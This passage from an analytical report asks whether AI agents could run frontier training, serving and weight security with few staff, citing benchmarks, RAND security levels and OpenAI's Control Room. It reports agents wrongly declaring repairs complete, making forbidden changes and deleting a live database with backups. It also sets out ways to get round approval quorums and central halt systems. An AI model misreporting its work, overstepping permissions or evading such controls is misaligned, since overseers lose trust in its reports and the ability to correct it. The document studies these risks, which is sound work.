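METR also found more uncertainty in the level of its time horizons than in their trend. In its data, 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. With data this noisy, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Leaving out public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model did very well on a few optimisation problems. METR considers the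 choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of curve.

### Clean tasks and messy work

These statistical criticisms move the dates by months. The objection that METR's tasks are unlike real work could be far more serious. METR warns against reading its chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers, though people who share it online often imply this, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In the March 2025 paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, especially where they got no clear feedback or had to search for information. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

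Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which would put the METR-style estimates at around nine hours and six hours.

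That gap is much larger than the factor of two or three that Redwood Research estimated for tasks inside AI companies. Part of the difference may come from the success rate. If real tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, an agent can succeed at half of fairly long tasks and still fail at more than a fifth of short ones. Naam also inferred the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the comparison is indirect. Finally, Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff gave to AI may have been impossible. At an 80% success rate, even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the horizon.

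If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would delay every date by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If so, the delay keeps getting longer, and adding 18 months won't correct the dates. But this evidence covers only four months at one company.

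Other evidence suggests the same but doesn't give a rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI has also found faster AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make training easier, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other work.

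Infrastructure work lies somewhere between METR's tests and Naam's research tasks. An agent can often check quickly whether errors have stopped or a training run has restarted. But a service can look healthy while the cause of the failure remains. In July, for example, OpenAI's login service would have passed a simple test just before the faulty update came back.

Background knowledge makes it harder still to compare an incident with METR's tasks, which require none. OpenAI's engineers, who knew their systems, first fixed the logins in under an hour. A capable engineer who didn't know them might have needed most of a day, which would make the incident a much longer task on METR's scale. A developer can give its agents some of this knowledge through past incident reports, system diagrams and instructions, if its engineers have written them down.

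### A stream of short tasks

METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on the problems separately. Much of the work of running a stack looks similar. An engineer restarts a failed job, moves traffic off a broken machine, deals with an alert and hands over to a colleague at the end of the shift. Nobody has to sustain one line of reasoning for 2,000 hours. An agent with a short horizon at a very high success rate could do much of this work. When ByteDance's training job hung, ordinary software kept the run going without any agent.

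Keeping jobs short may even help. In all four of Zhao's experiments with two open models, accuracy on the same first steps was lower when the prompt asked for twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain much of the drop. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that a developer might do better with many agents that each handle one incident than with one agent that watches the cluster for a month.

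An agent that gets one maths problem wrong loses one mark, but a mistake on a cluster can affect later work. If an agent wrongly clears a faulty processor for use, that processor may corrupt the next training run, and the agent that investigates will start from a false record. If it raises a memory limit to silence an alert, the new limit stays in place for everyone who works on the system afterwards. At 99% success, 1,000 jobs leave about ten mistakes. The harm depends on how soon someone finds them and whether they can still be undone, and a time horizon doesn't measure either.

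Long horizons help with the hardest incidents. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such incidents may be rare, but a single unresolved one can stop a training run. Replacing a storage system while it is in use also takes sustained planning. Agents with longer horizons should hand fewer of these jobs to people, which matters a great deal if five operators have to handle everything the agents can't.

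Even a time horizon of one work-year wouldn't show that agents could take over running the infrastructure. In METR's tests, someone has already identified the problem and written the instructions. An operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide which of 20 alerts matters, and sometimes leave a system alone. Incident-response benchmarks test more of these skills directly. METR's pass-or-fail scoring also gives an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck the same mark as one that deletes the data. On a real cluster, the first agent would need an operator for an hour, while the second could occupy all five operators for a week.

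## How reliable agents must be to run training and serving

A training run can stop several times a day and still finish close to schedule, because it can restart from its latest checkpoint. Restarting a service doesn't make up for an outage in the same way, because a user who needed an answer at noon gains little if the service recovers at one o'clock. Agents could therefore be reliable enough to run training well before they are reliable enough to run serving.

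### Training can go back to a checkpoint

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

Meta's training job ran on 16,384 synchronized GPUs, so a single failure could stop them all. According to Meta's account in Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, staff had to do significant manual work only three times, or for under 1% of the unexpected interruptions. Automation handled the rest, using ordinary software rather than AI agents. Staff may also have done smaller manual jobs that Meta didn't count as significant, and its engineers first had to build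 the tools.

Teams with fewer machines have done more of this by hand. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Spanish family of models, during which someone had to submit a new job after every error, although the cluster's scheduler could have queued the next job automatically. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use, swapped one in after each failure and restarted from the latest checkpoint. These procedures are fixed, so software could take them over without any intelligence.

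Larger clusters fail more often. If a job fails every *m* minutes on average, saves a checkpoint every *c* minutes and takes *r* minutes to restart, then

share of time lost ≈ (*c*/2 + *r*) / *m*

The *c*/2 term is the average time since the last checkpoint when a failure occurs, and the work done in that time is lost. Llama 3's job failed about every 186 minutes. If it had saved every ten minutes and taken ten minutes to restart, it would have lost an average of 15 minutes per failure, or 8% of its time.

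*TrainMover* (2024) reports that training jobs can now span hundreds of thousands of GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every half hour, and losing 15 minutes each time would waste about half the cluster's time. The developer would have to cut recovery time to a minute or two. On-call engineers can't respond that fast, so routine recovery at this scale has to run without people, whether or not agents are good at it.

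The number of operators needed for training depends on the few failures that software can't handle. If these made up the same share of failures as they did for Llama 3, a 100,000-GPU job would have about 18 of them in 54 days, or one every three days. If each one stopped training for eight hours while the crew slept, Llama 3's three would have taken up less than 2% of the run, and 18 would take up 11%. That delay would be expensive, but it wouldn't stop five people from finishing the run.

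This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of six. *TrainMover* also cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At that failure rate per GPU, Llama 3's job would have failed every half hour instead of every three hours.

Over three months at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 38,236 failures that came with a clear error message or code, and 5,948 harder ones that showed up only as a hang, a slowdown or odd training results. These totals cover every language-model job on ByteDance's platform, although *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) presents them as coming from a single run on 9,600 GPUs. If each of the 5,948 had taken an engineer an hour and a half, as one hang did when ByteDance's staff diagnosed it by hand, the work would have required about 17 full-time engineers. Removing whole groups of suspect machines without a diagnosis avoids most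 of that work.

Silent errors, like the one ByteDance's staff needed more than eight hours of tests to trace, are the main exception to training's tolerance of failure. ByteDance's software detects when the model's prediction error jumps fivefold, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that by then the wrong results have already affected the training. The latest checkpoint may be corrupted too, so the operator, whether human or agent, has to work out when the error began and return to an earlier checkpoint.

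### Serving has minutes to spare

Companies usually state availability as a percentage, which makes large differences look small:

| Availability | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

If every request had failed during OpenAI's 40-minute incident on 14 July, the incident would have used up nearly all the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month. On the same assumption, the seven-hour failure on 23 July would have used up nearly all the downtime that a 99% target allows. In practice, companies often count partial failures in proportion to the requests that fail.

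A simple example shows how good agents would have to be. Suppose that *k* incidents a month each take down the whole service. An agent repairs a share *a* of them in five minutes. It hands the rest to an engineer, and those outages last an hour. Then

expected downtime = *k* × (5*a* + 60(1 − *a*)) minutes

To reach 99.9% availability, the agent must repair at least 31% of incidents if there is one a month, 89% if there are four, and 99% if there are eight. A crew that halves the number of incidents by releasing fewer changes can therefore use much weaker agents.

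At 99.99% uptime, which allows about four minutes of downtime a month, even perfect agents would fail in this example, because four five-minute repairs take 20 minutes. The developer would need enough spare capacity to keep most faults from reaching users. At 99%, which allows about seven hours, agents wouldn't have to repair anything, since four one-hour outages total only four hours. Insiders who wanted a model only for their own use could accept 99% uptime or much less.

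### Repairing live systems

Researchers measure these skills by breaking copies of working applications and asking agents to fix them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) has 20 tasks built around a chat service modelled on Slack, an online shop and a business-management system. For each trial, the researchers started a fresh copy of the application, planted one or more faults and kept simulated users active. The agent had an hour, read-only access to logs and measurements, and limited ways to change the system. Ten models tried each task three times at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in total.

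A repair had to pass two checks. The outcome gate measured speed, errors and completed requests during three minutes of fresh traffic after the agent finished. The safety gate restarted the service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held, and confirmed that the agent had left data intact and stayed within its permitted changes. A similar check might have shown that OpenAI's first repair of its login service in July would not last.

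The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Averaged over all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra is 43% to 74%. More reasoning made little difference. Across eight of the models, the pass rate was 39% at the lowest effort setting and 44% at the highest, which cost 2.3 times as much.

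The failures fall into five main types, and a trial can appear in more than one row:

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |
| The agent changed something it was not allowed to change | 448 |
| The planted fault or its damage remained | 809 |
| The change did not survive a restart or a repeat of the fault | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |

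Agents usually found a useful repair quickly, making their first correct change in a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of trials they made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for instance while a backlog of requests was still clearing. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by spoiling its own repair. In 38 trials, it fixed a limit on database connections and later raised it too far.

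These tasks probably make agents look worse than ordinary incidents would, because Fu and colleagues aimed them at known weaknesses of frontier models.

Models can identify the cause of a failure and still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of 302 incidents in a demonstration online shop. The strongest systems named the faulty service in 91.4–99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5–62.0% of their repairs were invalid. A typical mistake was to restart a service when the fault was in the system it used to look up other services' addresses.

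This test is harsher than real work in one respect, because the models had to choose a repair from records and couldn't try it first. Even a correct general diagnosis was often not enough to identify a valid repair. When Qi and colleagues looked up the correct service and fault type in a fixed table of standard repairs, the result was valid in 59.9% of cases, about the same as the best model managed after a correct diagnosis. In the other cases, the right repair depended on details such as which setting to change and by how much.

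Agents that can experiment sometimes succeed without understanding the problem. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using early-2026 models on 90 problems. When their diagnosis was wrong, agents still fixed 22–62% of failures, because a familiar repair happened to work or because they saw the failure persist and tried something else. Overall, agents fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and fixed 60.7%.

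Its success rate fell to 28% on unfamiliar kinds of failure, which included hardware faults and faults that reinforce one another. In one problem, a disk returned occasional errors. Clark and colleagues describe two agents' runs on this problem. Both agents blamed the application, and neither suggested examining the disk. This is worrying for training clusters, where hardware causes most interruptions, though replacing the whole machine often makes the diagnosis unnecessary.

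Clark and colleagues also added brief, harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting. All the agents got worse at diagnosis because they tended to treat the first plausible oddity as the cause. Real systems always have some of this noise, so tests without it overstate how well agents diagnose faults.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares automated systems with human administrators on 106 database problems. The humans made a safe repair in 93.4% of cases and the best automated system in 17.9%. Together, the automated systems fixed 19.6% of the problems they tried, but only 12.4% safely, so more than a third of the repairs that worked broke a safety rule. Two of the systems used GPT-5.5, and newer models would probably do better. Still, *DiagDBench* (2026), a November benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases, also reports persistent limitations.

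The gap between 18% on one benchmark and 64% or 78% on others mostly reflects how hard each set of tasks is. A pass rate is easier to interpret when people have attempted the same tasks. A score of 64% would be close to human performance if experienced engineers scored 70%, but far below it if they scored 99%.

### Many faults at once

In most of these tests the agent starts with a known problem. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of a running service, where they had to notice problems from a stream of alerts. Every two minutes, the agent could look at the system for just under two minutes. About 60 faults arrived over an hour, with around six active at a time, and each disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes if the agent hadn't repaired it.

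Tian and colleagues scored ten methods on grouping the alerts that belonged to a fault, then finding its cause, then repairing it. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, almost all of it for the first two steps. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A script with no AI model, which looked up each alert in a fixed table and carried out the listed action, came second with 33.5. Several methods left users worse off than doing nothing would have.

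Tian and colleagues tested two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results are weak evidence about the best agents. They also deliberately set an extreme pace. In gentler runs with five faults that stayed in place until the end, one of these agents repaired half of them. With ten faults, it repaired 18%. Other conditions changed too, so the load doesn't explain the whole difference.

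How agents behaved when they had more faults to handle matters more for a small crew than their scores. As faults piled up, that agent went from filing about four incident reports per visit to 36, but made hardly any more repairs. If a developer's agents did the same, five operators would receive nine times as many reports during the worst hour of the year and would have to do most of the repairs themselves.

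### Starting a training run

A crew that keeps training models by known methods also has to set up new runs. In *Import AI 481*, Jack Clark (2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks. For each task, an agent gets 12 hours and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for data and computing power. The agent rents the machines, picks a design, trains the model and submits a working server that runs it.

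| | Gain with $10 | Gain with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 |

The best agent achieved 81% of the human researcher's gain on the small budget and 89% on the large one. It could carry out the whole process, from renting machines to serving the result, which is strong evidence that agents can do this work at a small scale. But $200 doesn't buy enough computing power to expose an agent to the problems of a frontier run, where thousands of machines have to work together for weeks and some break every day.

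*Singularity-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a developer's own work. Its six tasks include training a language model from scratch and managing a cluster that serves 28 models. It compares the agents' systems with ones that people built for real use, on identical hardware. But it only tests whether agents can build such systems, and an agent could be good at that without being able to keep one running for a year.

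### Why a pass rate is not a staffing figure

If agents pass 64% of a benchmark, people may have to do less than 36% of the work, because most real incidents are easier than benchmark tasks and ordinary software already handles many of them. A company can also let an agent retry, though this helps less if the agent keeps failing at the same tasks, as agents did in METR's tests.

GPT-6 Astra's results in Incident-Arena follow the same pattern. If each attempt at any task had a 59% chance, the model would pass five times in a row only 7% of the time, but Fu and colleagues calculate a figure of 33%. It failed four of the 20 tasks on all 15 tries. The success rates for each task make it possible to estimate what a second attempt would add:

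| Attempts | Share of tasks fixed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra once | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra twice, if every attempt had the same chance | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra twice, from its record on each task | About 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, then Claude Opus 5.5 | About 78% |

GPT-6 Astra failed four of the tasks on every try, so on this record, more attempts by it alone would never get beyond 80%. Adding Claude Opus 5.5 helps more because it has different weaknesses. For example, it passed one of those four tasks in 87% of its tries. A developer could benefit from having a competitor's model available, if it were willing to give that model access to its systems.

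These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the second agent starts with a fresh copy of the system, whereas in a real incident it would have to deal with whatever the first agent had changed. They also assume that somebody knows the first repair failed.

Agents often don't know when a repair is incomplete. In Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 trials, and they declared the job complete in 549 of those. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's pass rate and types of failure, about a third of its declarations of success were wrong. The benchmark gives no credit for asking for help, so agents might ask more often in a company that rewarded it.

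Fu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a fault came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In six of 17 trials, the agent reported that the problem remained. In the other 11, it reported success because a test had worked before the fault returned. The agent was overconfident rather than dishonest, but these reports of success would still mislead an operator.

An agent with a higher pass rate can cause more downtime if it makes such mistakes, as the earlier example with four incidents a month shows. One agent repairs 90% of incidents in five minutes and escalates the rest, which then take an hour. Its expected downtime is 42 minutes a month, just within the limit for 99.9% availability. Another agent repairs 95% in five minutes but wrongly reports the rest as fixed, and people take four hours to notice and fix each one. Its expected downtime is 67 minutes a month.

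A company can catch many false reports by measuring the service for a few minutes after each repair, as the outcome gate does, but this check will miss repairs that work only until the next restart. To find those, the company would have to restart services on purpose, which on a live system risks an outage.

Failures can also happen together. Every copy of an agent has the same blind spots, so if one copy can't fix a fault, the others probably can't either, and a single cause can send dozens of escalations to five people within minutes. Agents that run on the developer's own serving system could go down with it, so the developer would need a separate copy of the model, on separate machines, to repair the system.

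### What would show that agents can run the stack unattended

To show that agents are reliable enough to run training and serving, a developer would have to let them run a real training cluster and a real public service, with people acting only when an agent escalates or an automatic alarm goes off. Benchmark scores wouldn't be enough, because benchmarks test a limited set of faults over a few hours. The trial would have to include new releases, security fixes and hardware replacements. People outside the trial should plant some faults without warning and keep a log that the agents can't edit. The log should record every human intervention, including small ones, and every repair that an agent wrongly reported as finished.

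Showing that serious failures are rare takes a long time. If failures strike at random and a system runs for *T* years without a serious one, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year. After one year without a serious failure, the true rate could still be almost three a year. To show a rate below one a year, a developer would need three years without a serious failure, or one such year on each of three services that don't share weaknesses. Similarly, agents would have to handle 3,000 incidents in a row without a false report to show that their rate of false reports is below one in 1,000.

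It would be easier to show that agents can run training reliably than that they can run serving. Good evidence for training would be a frontier-sized run that spends at least 90% of its time on useful work, with no escalation that needs a human before morning. Llama 3's run came fairly close in 2024, but Meta had a full engineering staff standing by. For serving, the agents would have to keep a busy public service available 99.9% of the time for a year, with no more than five people answering their escalations.

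## What limits staff numbers in weight storage and security administration

Better agents leave less work for operators in training and serving. In weight storage and security administration, a company can also require three people to approve an action that an agent could carry out. Once agents do nearly all the routine work, the minimum number of humans in these two functions depends more on who has permission to act than on what agents can do. A change in permissions could then lower that minimum overnight, without any progress in AI.

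### Where the weights sit and what guards them

RAND's 2024 study recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places, where researchers can't freely copy them. The developer encrypts the files, and a separate key management system holds the keys that decrypt them. To load a model, a server requests the key from that system, which checks whether the server's account has permission.

Encryption makes a stolen disk useless, but it gives much less protection against someone who controls a running server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights inside a sealed area that runs only approved code. In mid-2024 RAND judged that the technology wasn't yet ready for this use.

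Administrator accounts can undo much of this protection. An administrator who can grant permissions or reset a colleague's login may be able to reach the weights without ever being on the access list.

RAND describes five security levels, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states. At the third level, which should withstand criminal groups and insiders, it suggests these limits:

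| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Copying the weights | 20 |

These are upper limits, so a company with five employees would meet all of them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

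Capping how much data each person can take out makes theft slower when fewer people take part. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 GB a month, and at most 50 accounts get this allowance. If the weights fill 1,000 GB, RAND advises assuming that a thief could make do with 100 GB or less. Taking out 100 GB would require more than eight years for one researcher, 20 months for five and two months for 50. Anyone with permission to copy the weights could take them without this delay.

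Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes similar measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two parties must authorize access to the weights. OpenAI said in October 2023 that Microsoft was the only outside party to which it gave the weights of its unreleased models, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. There appears to be no public count of the people with access at either company, though Anthropic's rule implies at least two if both parties must be human.

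### Routine work and rare acts

Agents can plausibly take over nearly all routine security work, such as reading logs, installing fixes and reviewing who has access. This is because a second agent can recheck a log and an engineer can usually reverse a bad update. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

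A few actions are much harder to reverse. If an agent deletes the last copy of the weights, the developer has to train the model again. If an agent replaces an encryption key and destroys the old one too early, any files still encrypted with the old key are lost. An administrator can revoke top-level access a minute after granting it, but by then the recipient may have created another account.

An agent's average success rate is almost no guide to how reliably it handles irreversible actions. Suppose it takes 100,000 actions a year, ten of them irreversible. If it got all ten wrong and everything else right, its success rate would still be 99.99%. Ten irreversible actions a year are also too few to measure reliability directly. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate on them is below 1%, the agent would have to perform about 300 in a row without a mistake, which would take about 30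 years.

A developer could rehearse these acts on copies of its systems in a few days. But the rehearsals would have to include the situations in which agents go wrong, such as when their instructions are vague.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared live system. Agents could act without asking for confirmation.

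When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8–67.8% of the time, depending on the model and the software around it. In many runs the agents did nothing, so the share of all runs was lower, at 27–46% according to the study's detailed results. The abstract describes the higher range as a share of all runs, and Fu and colleagues repeat this.

Most failures came from vaguely described targets. When the target was named exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and within bounds, compared with only 8.6% when the description was vaguest and could fit several objects. The agents were hardly more cautious when more was at stake, acting in 65.5% of runs where the harm would be contained and 64.0% where it would be widespread. This lack of added caution is the most worrying result for irreversible actions, because a careful engineer would stop and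 ask in such cases.

The models were small or older, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best current agents may do much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in 44.5% of runs in Anthropic's own coding software, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. One OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's software as in another company's. A developer could probably prevent many of these errors with better training and an easy way for agents to ask questions.

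Similar mistakes have happened on real systems. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 accident at PocketOS, which supplied software that car-rental businesses relied on. A coding agent working on a task in a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. The study also lists irreversible actions on live systems by agents from several other vendors, including Replit and Google (Gemini CLI). People make such mistakes too. The benchmark's tasks draw partly on the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017, years before such coding agents existed.

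The PocketOS accident was partly a failure of permissions, because the agent could reach both the live data and the backups. A developer can make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible by keeping backups that no agent can touch, or by delaying every deletion for 30 days. It can't make a leak reversible, because nobody can recall weights that an outsider has copied.

Better agents would reduce accidents, but the main reason to involve several people is to stop any one of them from abusing their authority. An agent that never made a mistake would still copy the weights for an executive who had permission to order the copy and planned to misuse it, unless the agent's training led it to refuse.

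### How a three-of-five rule works

Suppose a company gives five people the right to approve copies of the weights, and requires three of them to agree. An agent can do everything except sign. It prepares a request that lists the weights, the destination and the reason. Each approver reads the request and signs it with a physical security key. After the third signature, the system allows that one copy and records who approved it.

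In practice the company needs a few more than three approvers, because people fall ill or go on holiday. The table is based on the assumptions that the company can reach each person 90% of the time and that each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a plot. It is also based on the assumptions that these chances are independent from person to person and that a plotter knows whom to ask.

| Rule | Refusals needed to block | Chance of reaching enough people | Chance that enough are willing to plot |
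|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 99.95% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 20 | 18 | Over 99.99% | 32% |

Requiring three of 20 is weaker than requiring three of five, because a plotter has more candidates to choose from. The company could fix this by having the system pick three of the 20 at random for each request and requiring all three to agree. The chance that all three are willing plotters would then be 0.1%.

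A company can enforce its rule with software that counts approvals before releasing a key, or it can split the key itself. To split a key *s* among five people, the company picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives each person a different point on the curve

*y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Any three points determine the curve, and the curve's value at *x* = 0 is the key. For every possible key, there is a curve that fits any two of the points, so two people acting together learn nothing about the key. (In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.) An administrator can't lower the three-person threshold by changing a setting. But once three people have reassembled the key, anyone who keeps a copy no longer needs the others. The method therefore suits backups and master keys better than weights that servers load every day.

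Splitting the key among too few people also risks losing the data. For its highest security level, RAND recommends that nobody be able to recover a lost key. If a company followed this advice with a three-of-five split, it would permanently lose the data once three people had lost their shares of the key. With only three people and a three-of-three split, it would lose the data if one person lost their share.

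### When the rule becomes the limit

RAND's recommended staff numbers are the best evidence against the claim that permissions set the minimum team size, because the numbers depend on the amount of work and the expertise it requires. At RAND's first security level, the security team may be a single person. At the third, RAND recommends at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger, and at the fourth, about 100 people. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a speaker who had left Anthropic in 2022 said the company's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people.

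All these figures come from 2024, before agents could do much of the work. If the routine work takes *W* people, agents do a share *a* of it, and a rule requires *k* approvals, then

people needed = the larger of *W* × (1 − *a*) and *k*

The formula uses the larger of two numbers, the people needed for the remaining work and the people needed to approve requests, rather than their sum, because the same people can do both. A company with 5,000 employees would need a security team of 250 at RAND's third security level. If three people must approve each request, approvals limit that team's size only once agents do more than 98.8% of the work. For a team of 24, the threshold is 87.5%. Below these thresholds, staff numbers depend more on how much of the work agents can do.

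Even after that point, the company needs only three people, or about five to allow for absences, which is still a handful. People can sign a request without thinking about it. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people would approve a bad one. But approvers who see hundreds of requests a week are likely to stop reading them. A company would do better to require a quorum only for the few acts it can't undo.

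### People who can edit the rule

A rule is only as strong as the easiest way around it. Suppose a company requires three approvals to copy the weights, but has set up the rest of its systems like this:

| Way to copy the weights | People needed |
|---|---|
| Get the required approvals | 3 |
| Change the rule so that one approval is enough | 2 |
| Reset approvers' logins, register new security keys and sign in their names | 1 |
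| Take control of a server that has already decrypted the weights | 1 |

Weight storage and security administration needs at least one person. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. It recommends that at least two people approve any change to security-critical code, and calls it critical that nobody can bypass this approval, for instance by forcing a change through or opening the files directly.

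At the fourth level, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before such a change takes effect, so that others can notice and block it. The delay mainly defends against hackers who take over several employees' devices overnight. It would also help against insiders, because a plotter who lowered the quorum would have to go unnoticed for at least a day. RAND also recommends telling employees whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official of illegitimate access.

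A chief executive who can replace approvers could keep a three-of-five rule and fill all five places with loyal people, without touching the software. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it may change its measures, or turn them off for a model that proves less dangerous than it feared. That is reasonable for rules meant mainly to keep out thieves, but a rule the company can withdraw on its own is a weak defence against the people who run it. An approver whom the chief executive can't replace, such as someone at an outside body, would be a stronger defence.

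A developer's rules may also fail to cover its suppliers. An Anthropic security standard didn't aim to stop theft by certain insiders, but *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this exception can't reasonably include employees of Amazon or Google, whose companies have lasting access to systems that process the weights. Requiring a quorum of Anthropic's staff to approve access wouldn't stop a cloud employee who could get at the weights through those systems.

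### OpenAI's central halt system

In November 2026 OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a system that puts one kind of permission in one place. It tracks all the jobs in OpenAI's research infrastructure that generate model output, from training and evaluation to data processing, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how Control Room works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alarm or pause the job themselves by sending its ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the system that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because that system briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, all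 the jobs that depend on it lose their model output until it is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the public service has separate shutdown procedures.

This could be a powerful tool for oversight. If an employee authorized to use it discovered that colleagues were training a hidden loyalty into a model, that employee could stop the job in under a minute without having to persuade the engineers who run the cluster. The colleagues couldn't get around the system by breaking it, because that would stop their job.

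The same design could help a small group, because whoever controls the permissions could halt the evaluations most likely to expose a hidden loyalty and leave the secret training running. With a central switch, one person might be able to stop other people's research, which would once have required help from administrators across many systems.

Control Room could also require human staff. If it failed, repair agents that depended on it would stop too, unless the developer ran a separate model for them.

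The risk of misuse depends on which actions each person can take alone. A developer could let many employees stop a job but require approval from several teams to restart one or exempt one from monitoring. Five people running the whole company could adopt the same rule, but they would give all the approvals themselves.

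## What AI companies' own records show about agents and staff

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much work their staff hand to agents. These figures describe real work inside frontier developers, which benchmarks can only approximate. But the companies collected them mainly to measure how much AI speeds up research, so the figures cover researchers much better than the people who keep the stack running.

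### OpenAI's record of agent use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects. OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and converted the total into eight-hour workdays. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

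At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November some were using up to $23,000 a day. So a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the running time.

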